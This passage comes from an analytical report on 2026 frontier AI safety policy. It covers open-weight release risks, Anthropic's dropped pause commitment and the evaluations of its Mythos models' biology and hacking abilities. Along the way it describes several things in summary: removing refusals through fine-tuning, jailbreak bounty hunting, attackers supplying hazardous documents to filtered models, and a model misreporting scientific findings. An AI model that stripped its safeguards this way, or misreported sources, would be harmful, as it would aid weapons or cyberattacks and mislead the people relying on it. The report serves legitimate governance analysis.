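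OpenAI got a different result with gpt-oss. It filtered out hazardous biology and roughly halved some other biological data, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. The most likely explanation is that halving the data leaves a model plenty to learn from, while O'Brien's team removed nearly everything. Size could matter too, since a larger model may work out missing facts from related ones. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and scored only about 50% on a four-choice biology test even without filtering, so the result may not hold for a leading model. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as those models, though Moonshot's filtering targeted a skill rather than a body of facts.

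Filtering's second limit is that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for instance through a search tool. Adding another defence helped, but nothing the researchers tried withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Most of the gain in biology that Wallace and colleagues achieved came from removing refusals and from web browsing, and an attacker could use both on a filtered model. Still, a novice who must find the right documents gets less help than one whose model has already learned their contents. Filtering is therefore worth doing for biology if the developer starts before the main training run, but it does not justify publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

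### Small added risk and the rising floor

The strength of Kimi K3 led to a public dispute in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering restricting Chinese open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies had signed a letter against restricting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never sought a ban, and Anthropic called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Willison (2026) noted that Amodei also warned that people could misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

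Companies have commercial interests on both sides of this argument. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* accused a few leading companies of presenting open models as dangerous and their own models as the protection. Free models do undercut companies that sell access to their models, but they also help companies that sell chips.

Releasing weights has real benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient data to anyone, and a business can build on one without worrying that the supplier will change or withdraw it. Safety researchers need weights for some of their work. Moonshot argued that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that rarely get a security review. Open models are also cheap, which helps criminals as much as underfunded security teams. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus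 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Supporters of a release often argue that it adds little risk because people can already download a model that is nearly as capable. This is a good argument when the decision is considered on its own. If an equally dangerous model is already available, withholding another protects hardly anyone and denies everyone its benefits.

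This reasoning becomes a problem when every developer uses it. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability. No single release matters much, but after ten of them the freely available level has risen by 30 points, and nobody can lower it again. Wallace and colleagues wrote that developers must also consider absolute risk, or a series of small steps could bring open models to High or Critical. The clauses that let closed developers relax their requirements in response to competitors' releases create a similar danger.

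A developer can avoid the trap by using both tests. It should measure how much its model adds to what is already available, and it should also withhold the weights if it cannot rule out that a fine-tuned version would reach a threshold such as High, regardless of what others have released. The second test would sometimes mean withholding a model that adds little, which is a real loss, but it is the only one of the two that would ever prevent a release.

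The floor is also less fixed for some dangers than for others. A model's hacking skill becomes less useful to attackers as companies fix the flaws it can find and defend themselves with newer models, but advice on making a known pathogen does not go out of date in the same way. Developers therefore have more reason to be strict about biology, where the evidence on gpt-oss was weakest.

### How long a closed developer's restriction lasts

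Open releases also limit what a closed developer can achieve with safeguards. Once an open model has the same dangerous ability, attackers no longer need to get past the closed model's classifiers. AISI measures how long open models take to catch up by matching each one to the closed model it resembles and counting the months between their releases.

| Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Test | Gap |
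|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | Various | AISI's internal tests | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Separate hacking tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | Separate hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
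| Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Better-defended simulated networks | About 5 months |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Four months later, anyone could download a model that did about as well on individual hacking tasks, and AISI's testers found that its safeguards barely hindered them. Open models lagged by longer on simulated networks, which are closer to the whole attacks that OpenAI's threshold describes. AISI did little to elicit the open models' best performance, so the true lags may be somewhat shorter.

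These figures cover only cybersecurity. For biology, there is one rough comparison, between two OpenAI models. The fine-tuned gpt-oss of August 2025 was about level with o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, in April.

A closed developer's safeguards therefore keep a new hacking ability out of general circulation for about four to seven months. Delaying the release may gain more time, depending on how open developers catch up. Some may use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Amodei has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. If open developers rely on it, a two-month delay also holds them back by two months, and the public has six to nine months from when the closed model is ready until the ability spreads. If they make progress independently, that period stays at four to seven months, and the developer's customers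 wait longer for the model.

AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders. Four to seven months is long enough for companies to install overdue updates and scan important software, especially if the developer gives defenders early access, as Anthropic did with its Mythos models. It is probably too short for hospitals and factories to replace old equipment.

In July, AISI could not tell whether open-weight models would match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that closed models had made that April. Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that they can. OpenAI had concluded by 1 September 2026 that Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by the same gap, one with similar abilities would arrive between January and April 2027.

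## Anthropic's policy change of February 2026: what to do if safeguards will not be ready in time

A careful developer's safeguards protect people less once a rival offers the same dangerous capability without safeguards. Anthropic applied this reasoning to its whole safety framework on 24 February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

### The promise to pause

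In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes this passage to show how firm the promise sounded. In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable.

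The promise set no limit on how long a pause could last. That mattered little for Claude Opus 4, because Anthropic had already built the ASL-3 safeguards. At the next level, the company expected to need protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and that protection could take years to build.

According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy had allowed exceptions since its first version, which let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, had a much wider exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic never used the exception, and wrote in February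 2026 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ little for known chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but they differ greatly for models that could automate AI research. For those models, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a leading state could not cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic's own plan, which it could complete without being able to make that argument, is to fund ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and search the logs for problems, test its models' behaviour, and publish the results.

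As GovAI points out, Anthropic kept its existing protections and weakened only its promises about future ones. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy, along with cyber operations, which it had listed only as a subject under assessment. Two months later, closed models made unusually large jumps in hacking ability.

Anthropic replaced the pause with ways for outsiders to follow its decisions. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and the riskier ones it uses only internally. Each report must state the absolute level of risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models pose similar dangers, it must describe how it compares with them and what it has done to get governments to act. In that case, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit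 Trust, a separate body with a role in governing the company.

The second addition is a roadmap of safety goals with target dates. These are "not hard commitments", but Anthropic publicly grades its progress on them. One goal was to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bounty scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Because Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself, this is better evidence of effort than of safety.

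The third is external review. Anthropic must obtain a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers cannot judge the conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. Anthropic began getting reviews before it had to. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR could therefore disagree with Anthropic in public, but readers could not check who was right. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did so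 because the information could help other developers move faster.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Drops the promise to pause; adds risk reports, roadmap and external review |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; states that Anthropic remains free to pause when the policy does not require it |
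| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the threshold for automated research again; requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions; guarantees the full report to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

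On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current one.

A model that crosses the threshold for automated research counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic's remaining duties to delay depend on that term. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, with automation as a plausible cause. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve by a factor of 9 a year, counting both computing power and better methods, they would have to improve by a factor of about 81 that year.

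In version 3.4, Anthropic specified that the threshold is not met if AI tools make research much faster but something else slows it down, so that the overall pace of progress stays level. Anthropic's reason is that progress might continue at that pace instead of accelerating. This is a sensible way to define runaway progress but a poor early warning, because if the obstacle were a shortage of chips, progress could speed up sharply as soon as the shortage ended.

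Anthropic nonetheless told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a day earlier the company had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the company's research as a whole and the second is about a single model.

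### The clauses on competitors

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in an appendix on competitors, and their wording has not changed since version 3.0. One applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". In that case, Anthropic will require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" and will "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

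Under another clause, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, it must "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and delay until it does. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but need not delay.

None of this requires Anthropic to delay when a close competitor is careless, which is the situation that led it to rewrite the policy. The burden of proof has also moved. In 2025 Anthropic had to treat a model as dangerous if it could not show otherwise. Under this appendix, it has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors. It concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a clause applies, so uncertainty now favours going ahead.

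OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take other developers' actions into account. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires full safeguards by default but allows an exception if rivals are careless. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards to the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others followed.

| Framework | Default | What can change it | Conditions |
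|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Full safeguards for each threshold | Another developer reaches the threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | ASL-3 and the company's own plans | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all close competitors are demonstrably safe | Delay until it has a strong safety argument or matches the competitors |
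| OpenAI, 2025 | Full safeguards for each threshold | Another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | No meaningful rise in overall risk; public notice; safeguards stronger than the other developer's |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended safeguards for each threshold | Other developers do not adopt similar ones | None listed |

OpenAI's conditions are the best of these. If two companies both promised to stay more protective than any rival they cite, neither could use the other as an excuse to weaken its safeguards. Both could still lower their safeguards to just above those of a careless third company. Google DeepMind's wording sets no such minimum, and Anthropic's new default is low enough that the company seldom needs an exception.

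### The case for the change

Anthropic mainly argues that if a careful company stops while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

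Some of the safeguards also could not be achieved in time. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, saw no plausible way for one company to secure its weights against the best-resourced states by then. He believed Anthropic could be ready in time only if it paused, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect was the same.

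Karnofsky's third argument is that the fixed requirements were distorting safety work. Staff were under pressure to find that a model had not crossed a threshold if declaring that it had could halt the company. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's judgments had remained reasonable but said he had felt that pressure. The requirements also drew effort towards preventing theft of the model weights, and possibly away from duller security work that would help against more kinds of attack. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released Opus 4, which is consistent with this account because difficulty meeting the standard would have given the company a reason to redefine it.

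The old policy did some good. Karnofsky credits it with pushing Anthropic to build classifiers that resist jailbreaks, which took work from many teams with other priorities. He thinks this succeeded because the goal was public, ambitious and achievable, and that a roadmap can do the same without a threat to stop if the goal is missed. That is plausible, but the ASL-3 goal was both public and backed by such a threat, so this case can't show whether a public goal would have been enough by itself.

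A pause by one developer might also fail to alert others to the danger. As long as tests can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous, Karnofsky expected outsiders to see a pause as a false alarm and rivals to see it as an opportunity. He also thought that the leading developer could most credibly propose ending the race without a winner. GovAI argues instead that a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the risk seriously and might have prompted others to act, but neither view has a precedent to support it.

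### The case against

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic should not stop merely to keep its word, and approves of the company admitting the change before the promise came due. The objection is that people had relied on the promise. Oliver Habryka, a critic Mowshowitz quotes, recalled employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, said Anthropic and its staff had used the policy to dismiss criticism, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation.

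Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, conceded much of this. He wrote that much of the original text and many employees' statements had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgment. He disputed that the company's promises had made regulation worse, saying they were meant to give lawmakers a model they could adopt.

A promise to pause is useful mainly when the company would rather continue. Anthropic dropped its promise when its leaders thought they might soon have to keep it. Outsiders therefore have reason to trust its remaining commitments less, including the clauses on competitors, and Mowshowitz now prefers to call those commitments intentions.

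Other developers may also follow Anthropic's change. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. GovAI worries that these companies will cite Anthropic's reasoning to justify weakening their own promises, without adopting its risk reports. Each developer could then truthfully say that the others had no firm commitment to stop. If they all wait for evidence that the others are being careful before pausing, they may all go ahead, even though each would have preferred a joint pause.

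Chris Painter of METR raised a different concern, that without a fixed point at which to stop, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. A company can state in a risk report that the danger is now unacceptable, but GovAI doubts that this would attract as much attention as a halt, especially if the company also explains why it is continuing.

GovAI still mildly favoured the change. It compared three options: keeping the promise and falling behind, keeping it and then using the exception, or dropping it openly and adding other measures. It preferred the last as the most honest. But it thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level. If the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic also had more reason to campaign for regulation, and GovAI thought it was doing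 less of this than its argument called for.

### When pausing alone lowers the total risk

Suppose two developers, one careful and one less so, will soon have models above a dangerous capability threshold, and both need some months more to get their safeguards ready. Let one point of risk be a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. If both continue, the careful developer's model adds 4 points and the less careful developer's adds 6.

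If the careful developer pauses alone, its 4 points of risk disappear, but the rival gains customers, researchers and influence over how the industry behaves, which adds 7 points. If only the rival pauses, the careful developer also gains ground, but it handles its advantage better and adds only 1 point. We assume that the risk falls to zero if both pause until their safeguards work. Profits are in arbitrary units.

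| | Total risk | Careful developer's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pauses | 4 + 6 = 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the careful developer pauses | 6 + 7 = 13 | 1 | 8 |
| Only the rival pauses | 4 + 1 = 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Both pause | 0 | 4 | 4 |

With these numbers, Anthropic is right, because the careful developer gives up most of its profit and the world becomes more dangerous. A joint pause would remove all the risk and reduce each company's profit by one unit. But either company can double its profit by breaking the pause, so they need a reason other than profit to keep to it.

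A pause by the careful developer alone can lower the total if the rival is far behind. Suppose the rival can't take much advantage of the pause and adds only 2 points instead of 7. The total then falls from 10 to 8.

More generally, let *a* be the risk from the careful developer's model, *b* the risk from the rival's, and *s* the extra risk if the rival gains ground. Let *q* be the probability that the pause leads the rival to stop as well, by example or because a government steps in. The expected risk after a lone pause is (1 − *q*)(*b* + *s*), compared with *a* + *b* if nobody pauses. Pausing therefore lowers the total when

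*a* + *qb* > (1 − *q*)*s*.

In the original example, *q* must therefore be above 3/13, or about 23%. A 25% chance that the rival follows is just enough to justify the pause, since the expected risk is then 9.75 points with the pause instead of 10 without it.

Much of the disagreement about Anthropic concerns *q* and *s*. Karnofsky thinks hardly anyone would follow a pause, while GovAI thinks a pause is more likely to prompt action. The extra risk *s* depends heavily on how long the pause lasts compared with the developer's lead. A company three months ahead would lose little influence by stopping for six weeks, but after a two-year pause it could no longer compete. A pause by the leader may also slow rivals that learn from its models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", although he argues that it lets Anthropic pull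 other companies towards safer practices. The value of *a* is small if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and the company that estimates them benefits from estimating a low *a* and a high *s*. Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve such arguments, which is a partial check. Outside reviewers who could see the evidence and publish their own estimates would be a better check.

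The example also suggests that a developer could promise a pause of limited length, an option GovAI did not consider. Anthropic's old promise failed because it could have required a halt of several years, during which *s* would have grown very large. Anthropic could have kept a promise to stop for up to two or three months when safeguards were late, and used that time to finish them or seek an agreement. The clause on having a clear lead is similar, but it covers only highly capable models and requires evidence that Anthropic may never have.

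### A delay without a promise

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic nonetheless announced that it had delayed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no incident had prompted it. He also said that the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

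*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the step as a pause in general release. Unlike a delay in training, a pause in release does not put off the risks of theft and internal use.

Karnofsky had argued that a company without a binding rule could still pause when it made sense, and the delay supports that view. It also suggests that a short pause need not ruin a company. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of what the company lost to its competitors. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period and seriously hurt itself by doing so, but six weeks and a rising share price hardly meet that test. Amodei still describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

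Anthropic chose when this delay began and will decide when it ends. Under the old policy, it would have had to wait until the required safeguards were in place. Nolan reports no specific test that Anthropic must pass before training begins. If Anthropic published such a test before January, outsiders could tell whether it resumed because its safeguards were ready or because a competitor was catching up.

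## Anthropic's Mythos models, 2026: limited access and an uncertain biological threshold

Before its delay in November, Anthropic had already held back that year without a rule requiring it. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, and gave it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic released a successor to the public in June, with classifiers that passed most questions about biology and cybersecurity to a weaker model. By then it was also finding it hard to tell whether its models could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons.

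### Early access for defenders

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. It therefore offered the model through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain widely used software, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic wanted defenders to have such a tool before attackers did.

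Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, but no capability threshold triggered the decision. The company stated that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had stopped covering cyber operations on 24 February. That same day, it gave its staff an early version of the model, after a 24-hour check for misaligned behaviour that it had never before required at this stage. Outsiders learned of the model six weeks later. Withholding it was sensible, but outsiders could not have predicted the decision from the policy, and there was no published standard for when the restriction should end.

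The head start was useful. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month. The head start also lasted longer than the gap between public releases suggests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in early November, was about as good at hacking as Claude Mythos 5, which was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Defenders therefore had almost seven months before anyone could download a similar model, although finding a flaw helps only once someone has fixed it and users have installed the update.

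### One model in two versions

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Fable 5 is the public version. When its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities through distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners without the cyber safeguards, and Anthropic promised selected biologists a version without the biological ones. (Anthropic suspended access to both models on 12 June after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, and later restored it.)

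Rerouting makes a precaution less disruptive for users. Someone whose harmless question triggers the safeguards gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal, and Anthropic found that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the new safeguards. Rerouting works only if the weaker model is safe for the same questions, so Opus 4.8 keeps its own classifiers against help with known weapons. Software developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal by default and have to turn rerouting on.

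The cyber safeguards did well in early tests. In a bounty scheme, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days to spot attacks spread over many requests. Some business customers had previously been able to avoid having their traffic kept.

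Access widened in stages over the rest of the year.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners, for cybersecurity only |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public, with biology and cyber requests rerouted |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, with selected biologists to follow |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | The public; it may also look for flaws in source code |
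| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted life scientists, with vetted cyber users to follow |
| By November | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | The public and vetted organisations respectively |

Mythos 5.1 also powers Claude Security, a product that scans software for flaws and is open to all of Anthropic's large business customers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same division, in which the versions share one underlying model and the Mythos version is for organisations that pass verification.

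### What CB-1 and CB-2 mean

Anthropic redefined CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, on 26 May, two weeks before it released Mythos 5.

| | CB-1 | CB-2 in April 2026 | CB-2 since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Threat actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | A well-resourced team |
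| What the model does | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replaces the scarce expertise that is the main barrier to new weapons |
| How bad the weapon is | Serious potential for catastrophic damage | Potential for damage far beyond COVID-19 | Potential for catastrophic harm |

Under the current wording, a model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to design, test, produce and deploy a new weapon without recruiting "one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

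Anthropic had said in April that it would probably revise the wording. On a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave weapons developers "significant help", because they make almost any researcher more productive. The company had meant something much larger, like having a world-leading expert always available. This earlier statement makes it less likely that the company wrote the new definition to fit Mythos 5.

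The revision still mattered for Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to what the old wording described. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts that replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. A model could greatly speed up a weapons programme without replacing anyone in it. Mowshowitz would also prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count. The new wording is stricter in one respect, since the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. As with Google DeepMind's biology alert, Anthropic could have shown how much the change affected the verdict by assessing the model under both definitions.

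### Why Anthropic said yes to CB-1 and no to CB-2

Anthropic finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5 passes the CB-1 threshold, but treats it as though it does. The model gives specific information that saves even experts considerable time, and it combines knowledge from several fields. It is also generally stronger than earlier models for which the company could not rule out CB-1. Anthropic would therefore classify it as CB-1 unless compelling evidence showed otherwise. The company used the same reasoning for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and this reasoning has since become routine.

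For CB-2, by contrast, a model counts as below the threshold until the evidence is strong enough to place it above. Anthropic called Mythos 5 "near the border" and described its verdict as "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

Two weaknesses in Mythos 5 decided the matter: it recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it had poor strategic judgment, sometimes carrying out a plan after noticing a flaw in it. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it found the same two weaknesses and two more. The model sometimes misreported the findings of real scientific papers, and it drew up plans that ignored limits on staff or laboratory space.

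These are serious faults in a substitute for a leading scientist, so the verdict is plausible. But a well-resourced team would employ ordinary experts, who could catch many of the mistakes. CB-2 depends on whether such a team could do without the few people at the very top of the field, and a model may not need good judgment if competent biologists supervise it.

### The tests with people

The table gives the main results for three models. Anthropic set most of the cutoffs to indicate notable ability, and passing one does not by itself put a model over a capability threshold.

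| Test | Line set by Anthropic | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' rating of the help, 0 to 4 | Median of 2 suggests CB-1; a 4 from a third of experts, and at least three, suggests CB-2 | Median 2; no 4s | Chemists near 3; no 4s | Biologists' median 2; chemists 3, 3 and 0 |
| Fatal mistakes in a virus protocol, out of 18 | Average below 1.8 | 4.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
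| Plans for a catastrophic scenario | One credible plan that owes much to the model | None from 10 people | None without critical gaps, from 5 teams | Not reported |
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 | 0.77 and 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | Better than 75% of 57 specialists; better than the best | First line passed | First line passed | First line passed |

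In April's expert red-teaming, more than a dozen specialists used a version of Mythos Preview without refusal training to work on every stage of a hypothetical weapons project. On the rating scale, 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, 3 means it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 means it is like having a world-leading one. Several experts found that the model helped most in the subjects they knew least. One suspected this was partly because people miss errors outside their own field.

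The ratings depend heavily on how each expert reads the scale. In June, several reviewers said Mythos 5 gave help that "few people could provide on demand", which is almost the scale's definition of a 4, but no reviewer gave it a 4. In September, two chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as equal to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, the score for a model no more useful than a textbook. Anthropic also suspected that its red-teamers had used a somewhat weaker version than the released model, and said this modestly reduced its confidence.

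The virology protocol trial produced clearer numbers. Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons or defence, 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus already described in print. Graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the whole procedure fail. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 such mistakes on average, and the ten who used Claude Opus 4.6 made 6.6. Mythos Preview made 4.0 when it worked alone with software tools.

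The risk could grow much faster than the average number of mistakes falls. If the 18 points are independent and equally difficult, someone who makes 6.6 mistakes on average would write a flawless protocol about 0.03% of the time. The chance is 0.7% at 4.3 mistakes and 15% at Anthropic's line of 1.8. A model that removes two or three more mistakes could therefore make a flawless protocol about 20 times as likely, though carrying it out in a laboratory would still be hard.

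The trial was too small to measure such improvements well. People using the older Opus 4.5 made 5.6 fatal mistakes in an earlier round, one fewer than people using Opus 4.6, although they had four days instead of three to fit in the 16 hours. Since an older model appeared to beat its successor by one mistake, Mythos Preview's lead of 1.3 over Opus 4.5 is weak evidence of improvement. Anthropic reported no such trial for Mythos 5 or 5.1. A new result would have changed little in practice, because the test concerns known weapons, for which the safeguards were already on. But it was one of the few tests that the models had not come close to passing, so Anthropic could have used it to see how fast they were improving.

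In the catastrophic scenario trial, ten biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan the use of a biological agent, and outside experts graded the plans. No plan was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. Some participants started from unworkable ideas, and Mythos Preview elaborated on them without objecting. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high help from the model at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. In September, some of Anthropic's science fellows did a similar exercise with Mythos 5.1 and produced plans that were only marginally feasible.

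The strongest sign that Mythos 5 was near CB-2 came from an exercise with a harmless purpose. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without such a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI.

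This is consistent with the model cancelling out the specialists' advantage, which is close to what CB-2 describes. But with only six teams, luck could easily have hidden a moderate specialist advantage. Even if all six teams were equally good, generalist teams would take the top two places one time in five. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic described no comparison group without the model in either exercise, so the time saved is the graders' estimate.

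### The automated tests

The automated tests are of little use for judging the models' current abilities because most of the cutoff scores are too low. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the cutoff for virology questions with images. Mythos 5 scored slightly worse than Mythos Preview on both long virology tasks, which Anthropic attributed to shorter answers that skipped steps the graders rewarded.

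Another test, run with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, has models predict whether a harmless virus will still be able to assemble after changes to its shell. Anthropic's pass mark is the score of a specialised protein model. Every Claude model since Sonnet 4.6 has beaten it, so the test can't show which of them is near CB-2. When Anthropic supplied misleading data, most of the models did worse, but Mythos 5 did not, which suggests it has better scientific judgment.

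The RNA test leaves more room to measure improvement. A model gets a small set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of others and designs new sequences that should score well. On average, the Mythos models beat three-quarters of the 57 specialists who had taken the test since 2018, but not the best of them. Single attempts by Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 beat the best human score on one part of the test.

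Anthropic also tested whether the models could design DNA that gets past screening by companies that make DNA to order. The models did poorly, and Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that the scores reflect what would work in practice.

### Stronger safeguards below the threshold

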